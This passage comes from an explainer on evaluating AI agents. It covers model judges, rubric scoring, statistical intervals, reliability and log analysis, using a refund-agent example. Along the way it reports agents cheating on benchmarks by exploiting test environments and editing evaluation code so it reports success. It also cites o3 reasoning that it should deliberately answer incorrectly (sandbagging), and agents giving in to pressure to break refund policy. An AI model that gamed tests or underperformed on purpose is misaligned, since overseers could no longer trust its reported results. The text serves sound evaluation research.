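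Maintainers may be easier to please in ordinary work. The projects studied in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) merged 73.5% of the refactoring changes that agents proposed. Many of the merged changes caused new warnings from a code-quality checker, although they often removed old ones too. This result is hard to compare with METR's because people may have corrected the agents' work before submitting it, or the maintainers may have been busy and less strict than the reviewers METR paid by the hour.

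### Checking a model judge against people

Having experts grade everything is usually too expensive, so evaluators often use a model judge and check it against human grades on a sample. The largest such check discussed here is in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026). It covered agents' output, including valuation spreadsheets and slides, on 24 investment-banking tasks. Each task had a rubric of about a hundred yes-or-no criteria, 2,464 in total.

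Two practising bankers independently judged whether the output met each criterion, using the original files. They agreed on 92.1% of the criteria, and a senior reviewer settled the rest. In each disagreement, one banker was wrong by the standard of the final answer, so the bankers' average error rate was at least about 4%. A model judge could hardly be expected to do much better.

The agents' work met 66.3% of the criteria, so a judge that answered "yes" every time would have been right 66.3% of the time without finding any faults. To avoid rewarding this, Dücker and colleagues rated the judges mainly by F1 on the unmet criteria, which combines the share of real faults that a judge finds with the share of its reported faults that are real. The shop has to be even more careful, because if its agent handles 95% of requests correctly, a judge that passes everything will agree with the staff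 95% of the time.

Dücker and colleagues compared judges that could inspect the work to different degrees. Their own judge, Gandalf, is an agent that opens the finished files and can run calculations on them. Archipelago extracts the text of changed files and has a model grade it. AutoRubric uses only the log of what the graded agent did. The table gives the percentage of criteria on which each judge disagreed with the final human answers.

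| What the judge had to check | Gandalf (opens the files) | Archipelago (extracted text) | AutoRubric (log only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A figure copied correctly from its source | 4.8 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| A calculated figure | 7.0 | 9.0 | 11.8 |
| Dates and periods in the right order | 7.0 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| Accounting logic and conventions | 10.9 | 13.0 | 16.2 |
| Agreement between different parts of the work | 15.4 | 14.5 | 14.1 |
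| Visual presentation | 16.1 | 16.2 | 17.0 |
| All criteria | 9.2 | 10.3 | 11.1 |

A judge without the files did almost as well as one with them at checking copied figures, presumably because the log records what the agent typed. It did worse at checking calculations and accounting, which depend on the finished spreadsheet. But even with the files, Gandalf was about as bad as the others at judging appearance and tracing a value from one part of the work to another, so a person should probably still check those.

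The differences were much larger on a second set of tasks, such as managing calendars and contacting people. Archipelago made mistakes on 21.8% of the criteria, compared with 5.3% for Gandalf and 7.6% for AutoRubric. These tasks often ended in a sent message or a new appointment, and extracted file text is poor evidence of either. Gandalf's developers haven't released this second set, so outsiders can't check the result.

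A newer or more expensive model isn't always a better judge. Gandalf reached an F1 of 0.883 with GPT-5.4 Mini, but 0.849 with the newer GPT-6.1 Sol. With written guidance on banking conventions, Gandalf found more of the real faults but also raised more false alarms, with no clear gain overall. Grading all 24 tasks with the fairly cheap Gemini 3 Flash cost $9.81, or about 41 cents per task. AutoRubric with GPT-5.4 cost $189 for one task because it sent the whole log again for every criterion, and the researchers stopped the run.

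A model judge might also favour output from its own family. Ye and colleagues tested this on conversation tasks where Claude Opus 4.6 played both the customer and the judge. They reran three models with Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 in those roles. Claude Opus 4.6 stayed first, leading by 2.6 points with a Claude judge, 2.6 with GPT and 5.3 with Gemini. This result is reassuring for this benchmark, but three models are too few to rule out favouritism in general.

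The evidence given to the judge matters most when an agent can claim to have done something it hasn't. *LifeVal* (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of 169 everyday tasks, such as managing money or looking for a job. The model judge receives the agent's answer, any files the agent made and a record of what changed in the accounts it used. The judge's instructions are to give credit only for actions the agent completed. The refund agent's judge would likewise need the payment record to check whether the agent had issued the refund.

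The shop can check its own judge by having two senior staff grade outcomes from practice requests without seeing the judge's decisions. A good agent won't make many mistakes, so the shop should add some wrong outcomes on purpose, such as a payment of half the price. It can then measure how often the judge accepts right outcomes and how often it accepts wrong ones.

### When partial credit helps

A rubric can give partial credit to work that doesn't fully succeed. Partial credit is useful when few outputs pass, because two agents that both fail every complicated request may still differ in how often they find the right order. It can also show that a rejected output was nearly good enough. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, but rated about 85% as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptance. Much of the noise in their decisions may therefore have come from disagreements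 about finishing touches.

Partial credit is misleading when one mistake makes the rest of the work worthless. Suppose the shop gives a quarter of the marks each for finding the order, applying the right rule, paying the right sum and using the right card. An agent that sends the full price to a stranger's card gets 75%, and so does one that pays the customer a few pence too little. If the shop averaged these marks over 200 requests, the result might not distinguish a dangerous agent from a slightly careless one.

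One solution is to make some requirements compulsory. In FrontierCode, maintainers mark certain criteria as "blockers", and a solution that fails any of them scores zero. If it meets them all, its score depends on the weighted total of the criteria it meets. Claw-Eval treats safety in a similar way:

score = safety × (α × completion + β × robustness)

Completion is the share of the task the agent finished, weighted by importance. Robustness is the share of failing tools that the agent later got to work, or 1 if none failed. The two weights, α and β, add up to 1. If the agent takes an action the task forbids, safety drops to zero, which makes the whole score zero.

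Somebody still has to decide what should be compulsory, and reasonable people may disagree. One FrontierCode task asked for a new function to print all the program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. Users saw the same output, but the code failed a blocker because a later change to the function could send the lines to different places. A maintainer who will look after that code for years has good reason to insist on this, but someone who needed the program for an afternoon might only have taken off a few marks.

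The shop can treat a wrong payment as an automatic failure and give partial credit for the tone of replies. It should report the two results separately, because its written claim covers only decisions.

### Output that satisfies the grader and defeats the purpose

Suppose the shop's checker counts a request as settled when the agent has closed the case and made no wrong payment. The agent could close every difficult case and ask the customer to submit a new request. It would pass the check while the customers were still waiting for their money. The agent might do this simply because closing cases has worked before, without any intention to deceive.

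Evaluators can look for this kind of gap before they use a grader. Each FrontierCode author imitates a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with a bad solution. The author then writes a good solution that differs from the expected one, to check that the grader accepts it. FrontierCode also runs the agent's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they should fail. At the shop, a clerk could try for an afternoon to get bad refund decisions past the checker.

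Some agents break the rules of the test itself, and scoring then becomes difficult. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. METR uses over a hundred tasks and estimates the length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this the 50% time horizon. It counts as cheating any attempt in which the model exploits faults in the test environment, or uses a method the task doesn't allow, instead of solving the task as intended. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

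| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. That is the right choice for judging whether a system does its job, because a system that cheats hasn't done the work. But the resulting score may underestimate the system's ability, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. An estimate of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

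Counting the attempts as successes would credit the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmark results and the general trend to conclude that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models.

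METR also believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ elsewhere. It did the evaluation under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says this review didn't change its conclusions.

Other evaluators now look for cheating as a separate step. LifeVal uses a second model judge to detect whether an agent has used the test environment's internal connections, which a real website would be unlikely to leave open, and gives the attempt zero if it has. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the updated benchmark also gives zero to runs that consult sources containing the solution, while allowing ordinary use of the internet. These detectors can make mistakes too, either passing a run that cheated or giving zero to an honest one, so a person should read at least some of the flagged runs.

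If the refund agent cheats, the shop should count the request as failed and publish the number of such cases beside the score. To find out whether the agent could have settled those requests properly, the shop can close the loophole and run them again.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The shop's automatic checker passes 140 of the 200 outcomes, or 70%. The shop compared the checker with senior staff and found that the checker accepts 95% of right outcomes and 20% of wrong ones. These invented figures are enough to estimate how many outcomes are actually right.

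The checker's passes consist of right outcomes that it correctly accepts and wrong outcomes that it accepts by mistake:

observed rate = true rate × share of right outputs accepted + (1 − true rate) × share of wrong outputs accepted

With the shop's figures, this becomes

0.70 = true rate × 0.95 + (1 − true rate) × 0.20

Multiplying out the last part gives 0.20 − 0.20 × true rate, so the equation simplifies to 0.70 = 0.20 + 0.75 × true rate. In general:

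true rate = (observed rate − share of wrong outputs accepted) ÷ (share of right outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted)

The refund agent's estimated success rate is (0.70 − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20), or about 67%, so roughly 133 of the 200 outcomes are right. The checker accepts about 127 of those and about 13 of the 67 wrong ones, for a total of 140.

The correction is small only because the two kinds of mistake partly cancel out. The checker still misgraded about 20 requests. It also narrows the range of possible scores, from 20% for an agent that got everything wrong to 95% for a perfect one. An agent that was right 95% of the time, the threshold in the shop's claim, would score about 91%. The shop would wrongly reject that agent if it compared the checker's score directly with the threshold.

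METR's adjustment for strict maintainers is a special case of this formula. Dividing by 68% is correct if maintainers accept 68% of good changes and never accept a bad one. If they also accepted 10% of bad changes, a model with a 34% acceptance rate would have a true rate of (34 − 10) ÷ (68 − 10), or about 41%, instead of 50%. Maintainers do sometimes accept bad changes, as the ones who merged useless performance fixes did.

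The corrected success rate also depends on how accurately the shop has measured its checker's errors. The refund agent's true success rate would be about 71% if the checker accepted 10% of wrong outcomes, but about 62% if it accepted 30%. If the checker accepts right and wrong outcomes equally often, the denominator of the fraction is zero, and the true rate can't be recovered because the checker's results contain no information about it.

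The checker's error rates have to come from outcomes like the ones in the test. A checker that works well on damaged kettles may do badly on disputed deliveries. The rates can also change when the vendor improves the agent, particularly if the vendor used the same checker to tune it. The agent's remaining mistakes may then be mostly ones the checker misses, in which case the old 20% will be too low.

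The formula estimates a total and can't be used to identify which outcomes the checker misgraded. With only 200 requests, senior staff could reread them all and skip the correction. Rereading only the 60 failures would make the score less accurate. Staff would find about seven right outcomes among them and raise the score from 70% to about 73%, further from the true 67%, because they would miss the 13 wrong outcomes among the passes.

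## Measuring how often the system succeeds

The shop's checker passed 140 of the 200 outcomes, or 70%. Another random sample from the same quarter might have produced 133 passes or 148, because some samples contain more difficult requests than others. To predict how the agent will do on untested requests, the shop has to work out how far the agent's usual pass rate could be from 70%.

### How much 200 requests can settle

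The standard error of a score measures how much the score typically varies from one sample to another. For a pass rate, the formula is:

standard error = √(pass rate × (1 − pass rate) ÷ number of requests)

For the refund agent, the standard error is √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 200), or 3.2 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors above and below the 70% pass rate gives a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 76%. If the shop repeated the test many times with fresh requests, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true pass rate. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of requests, the shop would need 800 requests to halve the width of its interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing the standard error and the number of items beside every score.

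That interval is for the share of outcomes the checker passes. Correcting for the checker's mistakes gave an estimate that 67% of outcomes are really right. The correction also divides the standard error by 0.75, which raises it to 4.3 points and widens the interval to about 58% to 75%. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the checker's error rates as exactly known. If the shop had measured them on 100 right outcomes and 50 wrong ones, the standard error would be about 5.4 points. Still, all these intervals lie far below the 95% threshold, so the shop doesn't need more requests to conclude that the agent misses it.

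Approving a good agent takes more evidence. Suppose senior staff make no mistakes in grading a better agent, and the shop wants the whole interval to lie above 95%. The agent would have to get at least 197 of the 200 requests right. (This figure uses Wilson's interval because the simple formula is unreliable near 100%.) An agent that is right 97% of the time would manage this in only about 15% of tests. The shop could instead accept any score of 95% or more, but then an agent that is right 94% of the time would pass in about a third of tests. Miller advises evaluators to do this kind of calculation, called power analysis, before running a test.

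### Related requests and repeated attempts

The formula assumes that the results of the requests are independent. As an extreme case, suppose the 200 requests concerned only 20 faulty products, with ten requests each, and the agent got either all ten right or all ten wrong for each product. The shop would then have only 20 independent results. With the same 70% pass rate, the standard error would be 10.2 points and the interval about 50% to 90%.

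Most groups of related items are less alike than that. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which measures how alike they are:

clustered standard error = √(ordinary standard error² + sum of products ÷ number of items²)

To get the sum, the evaluator takes every pair of items from the same group, multiplies the amounts by which their two scores differ from the average, and adds the products. Each pair counts twice, once in each order. If items in a group tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows.

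In real results from Anthropic's models, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary error on DROP, a benchmark with several questions about each passage of text. It was 1.88 times the ordinary error on MGSM, which translates the same maths questions into several languages, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. The shop's random draw mostly avoids the problem, unless one bad delivery of vases produced a large share of the quarter's complaints.

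Repeated attempts at the same request are also related. If the agent tries each of the 200 requests five times, the shop has 1,000 results but still 200 requests. It should average the five attempts at each request, then calculate the standard error from the 200 averages. The extra attempts reduce the error from random variation in the agent's responses, but not the error from which requests the shop happened to draw. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, two attempts per question reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third compared with one, and four reduce it by half. More attempts can't reduce it by more than two-thirds.

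According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, chance can make two runs of the same model differ in score by more than the published gap between two models.

When the shop compares two agents, it should give them the same requests and look at where they disagree. Suppose that out of 200 requests, both agents get the same 135 right, the rival alone gets another 15, and the first agent alone gets another 5. The rival's score is then 5 percentage points higher (150 right against 140), with a standard error of 2.2 points and a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 9.3 points. If the shop treated the results as separate samples, the standard error would be 4.5 points, and the difference could easily be luck. The paired comparison is more precise because a difficult request usually lowers both scores.

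### Accuracy on the test and accuracy on the work

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, published by NIST as AI 800-3 in February 2026) distinguishes two things a pass rate can measure. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of items in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the potential items similar to those in the test.

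If the refund agent always gave the same response to a given request, it would pass the same 140 of these 200 requests every time, and its benchmark accuracy would be exactly 70%. But the shop would still be unsure how the agent would do on other requests, so the interval of 64% to 76% would still apply. The shop needs to know the generalized accuracy, because it will never receive exactly these 200 requests again.

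This distinction can change which model appears better. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, one model is better on the benchmark's questions, but there is too little evidence that it would be better on similar ones.

Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. It treats the chance of a right answer as depending on both the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty, and estimates the two together. It also treats the questions as a sample from a larger population. When its assumptions fit the data, it usually gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than averaging does. It requires more assumptions than averaging, but evaluators can check some of them.

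The researchers applied the method to 22 models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Models averaged roughly 83% on both a set of problems about simple tables and a set about logical fallacies, but on the table problems their success varied more from question to question and less between attempts at the same question.

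The shop would gain little from this method if it tested only one agent, once on each request, because it couldn't tell a difficult request from an unlucky attempt. It would need to repeat the requests or test several agents.

### An average hides consistency

Two measures make inconsistency visible: pass@k, for which one success in k attempts is enough, and pass^k, for which all k must succeed. If every attempt at a request has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the formulas for that request are:

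pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The evaluator then averages the results over all requests. The table shows three invented agents that each succeed two-thirds of the time on average.

| Chance of success | Average | All five attempts succeed | At least one of five succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds on every request | 67% | 13% | 99.6% |
| Certain on half the requests, one-third on the rest | 67% | 50% | 93% |
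| Certain on two-thirds of requests, zero on the rest | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The top and bottom rows are the extremes for an agent with this average, so the shop can't calculate pass^5 from the 67% alone. It has to run each request several times.

An agent like the one in the bottom row may be easier to use. If it fails on every disputed delivery, for example, the shop can send those to staff and let the agent handle the rest. The agent in the top row could fail on any request. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from researchers at Princeton University, makes the same point about models with equal accuracy.

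Most customers ask for a refund only once, but consistency still matters to them, because two people with the same broken kettle should get the same decision. It also matters when someone submits the same claim repeatedly. If the agent wrongly pays a certain fraudulent claim 10% of the time, a fraudster who submits it five times under different names has a 41% chance of getting paid at least once.

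### Has reliability risen with accuracy?

In the largest comparison covered here, reliability rose much less than accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves web browsing and files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. The study left out τ-bench's other 24 original airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in them.

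The study divides reliability into four dimensions, based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Dimension | How the researchers tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran every task five times | Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so every time |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, caused tool failures and changed data formats | Most agents coped with the technical changes, but rewording still caused many to fail |
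| Predictability | Asked agents how confident they were after each task | Recent models' confidence matched their average success better, but didn't always separate successes from failures |
| Safety | Had a model judge look for broken rules and rate the harm | Recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation on τ-bench |

The outcome consistency score for each task is (2 × success rate − 1)². An agent that succeeds on all five attempts scores 1, and one that succeeds on four scores 0.36. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the preprint's formula wrongly scored every task with mixed results as zero, so the corrected figures replace the earlier ones.

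Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they can solve a problem in more ways.

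The apparent size of the improvement depends partly on the scale. On the tracker's leaderboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect. The least reliable agent is therefore more than twice as far from a perfect score as the most reliable one. Most of that difference comes from predictability, which ranges from 0.43 to 0.84. Consistency ranges only from 0.69 to 0.84, so the tracker supports the specific claim about consistency better than a claim that reliability has barely changed.

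The study uses two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. They acknowledge that this may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure.

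A shop choosing an agent today has to measure both its accuracy and its consistency. Rabanser and colleagues accept that inconsistency could in principle disappear as models improve, because a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent. But they say current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

### The success rate changes the verdict

An agent that looks impressive when required to succeed 50% of the time can look weak when the requirement is 80%. METR's time horizons show this for software work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR later used this measure for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 80% horizon is the same measure at an 80% success rate.

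To find these lengths, METR's researchers time or estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, then run the model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. They fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, then find the lengths at which that chance is 50% and 80%.

On the original set of tasks, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Someone who wants a first attempt at an afternoon's programming might be happy with this model, but someone who needs four successes in five would need to give it much shorter tasks. Extending the same curve to the shop's 95% would give a horizon of about two minutes. This is a rough extrapolation from software tasks rather than refunds, but it shows how much the verdict depends on the required success rate.

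These estimates are old and imprecise. The 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from under 2 hours to about 21 hours. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks, which raised the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5 hours 20 minutes and the estimate for GPT-5 from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had human times that were measured rather than estimated. The June estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were less certain still, because the model cheated. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that model capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

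The curve may be too simple. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the AI systems. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small change in success rates could also move an 80% horizon of 27 minutes a long way within the 2-to-30-minute range.

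Results can also differ on messier work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites data on real work inside OpenAI, where the 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is a good reason not to apply those extrapolations to ordinary work, but it doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

### Choosing a measure for the decision

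| Decision | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Whether an agent can handle a kind of request at all | pass@k |
| How many requests staff will have to put right next quarter | Average success rate, with an interval for generalized accuracy |
| Whether the same request will get the right decision every time | pass^k |
| Which of two agents succeeds more often | Paired difference on the same requests |
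| Which decisions staff should check | How well the agent's confidence separates right from wrong |
| How long a software task to hand over | Time horizon at the success rate the user needs |

Pass@k also suits work where a success is easy to recognise, such as programming with a good test, where the programmer can discard nine failed attempts out of ten. It would overstate how often the refund agent succeeds, because that agent gets only one attempt at each request.

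Staff can use an agent's confidence to choose which decisions to check only if the agent reports lower confidence on the requests it gets wrong. An agent that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every request is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help staff find the 30% it gets wrong. If its confidence were lower on those requests, the shop could let it settle the requests where its confidence is highest and check the rest.

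The score a system needs also depends on who receives its output. Rabanser and colleagues say an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when working on its own if it fails unpredictably on the other 10%.

Testing the shop's limit on payments outside the policy takes far more requests. Even if an agent made no such payments in 200 requests, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 15 in a thousand, because an agent with that rate would get through 200 requests without one about 5% of the time. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence, the shop would need about 3,000 requests without such a payment.

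## Finding out why a system failed

The checker rejected 60 of the refund agent's 200 outcomes, far too many for the shop's 95% threshold, but you can't tell from that count what went wrong. The agent may have misread the policy, run out of time, received an incomplete order file, or made a correct payment that the checker didn't recognise. Retraining might stop the agent misreading the policy, but it won't fix incomplete order files or a faulty checker.

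### Tracing a single failure

When a request fails, the shop can read the log from the beginning and look for the first step where a competent clerk would have acted differently. That step is the most useful one to find because later mistakes often follow from it. Suppose a customer who has bought two kettles wants a refund for the newer one. The agent opens the older order, finds that the return window has closed, and refuses. It applied the return rules correctly but to the wrong order. Somebody who read only the end of the log might think the agent had misunderstood the rules.

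Opening the wrong order isn't necessarily the agent's fault either. If the customer gave the order number and the agent ignored it, the agent made the mistake. If the search tool returned only the oldest order, the scaffold needs repair. If her message didn't make clear which kettle she meant, the agent should have asked, and a task that expects an immediate refund is faulty.

The table lists the main causes of failure, what to look for in the log, and a test that can confirm each one.

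| Cause | Sign in the log | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The task | The records contradict the expected answer, or strong agents fail as often as weak ones | A clerk who hasn't seen the answer tries the task with the agent's files |
| The grader | The final records look right, but the checker rejects them | Senior staff grade the outcome without seeing the checker's decision |
| The scaffold | Error messages such as "command not found", or the same failed action over and over | Supply the missing tool or information and rerun |
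| The budget | The run stops at a limit while the agent is still making progress | Rerun with more time or tokens |
| A refusal | The agent declines, or keeps busy with something else | Reword the request harmlessly, or switch off the safeguards, and rerun |
| Deliberate underperformance | The agent's written reasoning gives a motive for failing | Remove the motive from the instructions and rerun |
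| Lack of ability | The agent has what it needs, tries, and gets it wrong | Try simpler versions, then restore the difficulty one part at a time |

Lack of ability should be the last explanation considered, because the other causes can produce the same score. But ruling them out isn't quite enough, since the evaluator may have missed something. Testing the agent on simpler versions of the task gives more direct evidence. If it handles every order with one item but fails whenever a customer returns two items out of three, it probably has trouble with partial refunds.

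A rerun can also succeed by chance. An agent that succeeds on a request half the time will pass about half its reruns even if the shop's change has no effect. The shop should therefore compare several reruns with the change to several without it.

Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is the hardest cause to confirm. In one experiment, OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would have bad consequences, so "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". Finding a statement like that in a log is strong evidence of sandbagging, but not finding one is much weaker evidence of an honest attempt, because a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that affects its answer.

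### Reading many logs

One person can read 60 logs about refunds, but large evaluations produce thousands of logs, some of them very long. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend this procedure:

1. Define the purpose, such as checking whether the test worked as intended.
2. Put the logs in a database with a consistent format.
3. Explore them, starting by hand.
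4. Turn the general question into a precise one, with signs that somebody can look for.
5. Build a scanner, which is a program or language model that looks for those signs.
6. Check the scanner against human labels.
7. Analyse the results statistically.

The second step often includes removing incomplete runs. The shop should keep them here, because they include the time-outs it wants to explain.

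Dubois and colleagues illustrate the steps with Cybench, a set of 40 computer security challenges that an agent attempted ten times each. The scores were unexpectedly low. When the researchers read some failed runs, they found agents that called key steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found only a few such cases, because models refused in many ways.

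The researchers then had a language model sort the runs into four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, avoiding the task without openly refusing, and persistent refusal. The model had to read each log in full, since an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In early trials it sometimes continued the security challenge instead of grading the log, so the researchers made its instructions clearer. They used Inspect Scout, a free tool that UK AISI worked on with the company Meridian Labs.

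The choice of logs to read by hand affects what an evaluator finds. Dubois and colleagues suggest including passes as well as failures, runs that came close to a limit, and tasks whose results varied across repeated attempts. A pass in suspiciously few steps may mean that the agent found a shortcut.

Scanners need similar checks. They sometimes report things that aren't in the log, so it helps to make them cite the passage that supports each claim. If a scanner only flags suspected refusals, somebody should also read a sample of the logs it didn't flag, to look for refusals it missed.

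Something that is common in failed runs didn't necessarily cause the failures. If database errors appear in a fifth of the refund agent's failures and also in a fifth of its passes, they probably didn't cause the failures. Even if the errors were clearly more common in failures, there could be another explanation, such as difficult requests needing more database searches and so running into more errors. Repairing the database and running the same requests again would provide better evidence.

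### How far causes outside the model can move a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read hundreds of logs from well-known agent benchmarks and compared their findings with other evaluators' reports. Their paper, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, identifies three threats to an evaluation's credibility, each of which undermines a different conclusion that people draw from a score.

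The threat to internal validity is that the score may not reflect the agent's ability. Some faults make it too low:

- A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks from METR, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance.
- CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce scientific results, accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers. This led to a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy.
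- The research lab Transluce raised performance on a security test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages.
- In one evaluation, the benchmark told the agent not to answer when unsure, while the scaffold encouraged it to return as much as possible.

Other faults make the score too high. Agents have found answers online, copied a bug fix from a later version of the project, and changed the evaluation code so that it reported success.

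A real ability may not carry over to ordinary work, which is a threat to external validity. A web agent that compares prices well may still be of little use if pop-ups regularly stop it. A low score can also hide progress. On SciCode, a hard set of scientific programming problems, some agents wrote tests for their own code, which helped with intermediate steps but rarely led to a complete solution.

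A safety evaluation may miss harmful actions when a system's score is acceptable. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount, and a study in which nearly 40% of web agents' successful tasks involved a policy violation. A pass rate also counts a small error in a line of code the same as the deletion of a whole branch of a project, since both are failures.

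### Half the airline tasks were faulty

Kirgis and colleagues then applied their method to the airline half of τ-bench, using results from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They began with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks on which more capable agents did relatively worse. Both patterns suggest a fault in the task. Two model judges then read the logs, the airline's policy and the answer key, and the team checked every task by hand.

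The judges followed these instructions:

1. If the run passed, stop.
2. If the agent clearly broke the written policy, blame the agent.
3. If it ignored the customer's main requirements, blame the agent.
4. Otherwise, check whether the answer key contradicts the policy or the database, and whether the request has more than one reasonable interpretation.
5. Blame the benchmark only if one of those faults best explains the failure.

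The team found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected actions violated the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions. The other eight had database or grading errors, including a cabin upgrade tool that changed the price but not the cabin.

On all 50 tasks, the average pass^5 (the chance that all five attempts succeed) was 20.8%. Removing the faulty tasks nearly doubled it, to 40.0%, without any change in what the agents could do. These averages imply that agents succeeded in all five attempts on only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks. The agents still don't look reliable, since they failed at least once in five attempts on 60% of the sound tasks.

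The corrected figure may be too high, because the instructions exclude every run that passed. Following them can reveal agents that the benchmark wrongly failed, but not agents that it wrongly passed. Wrong passes are a concern on this benchmark because an agent that did nothing could pass 38% of the tasks.

People also disagree about which tasks are faulty. A team at Amazon had independently flagged 24 of the 50, and its verdicts matched those of Kirgis and colleagues on 41. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues had judged faulty by hand, but also flagged 12 they had judged sound. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 of the faulty tasks and flagged nine sound ones. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a model can read logs competently even if it is unreliable as an agent, because looking for one behaviour is easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. Their results support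 using models to make a shortlist, but not to decide which tasks to remove.

The logs also showed how the agents responded in the 13 sound tasks where the simulated customer pushed them to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 scores were similar. Both models are old, but a shop whose customers argue about refunds should check for the same difference between the agents it is considering now.

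### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Apple researchers claimed that reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, collapse on hard enough puzzles. Much of the argument that followed was about whether the models, the puzzles or the limits on output caused the failures.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make larger step by step:

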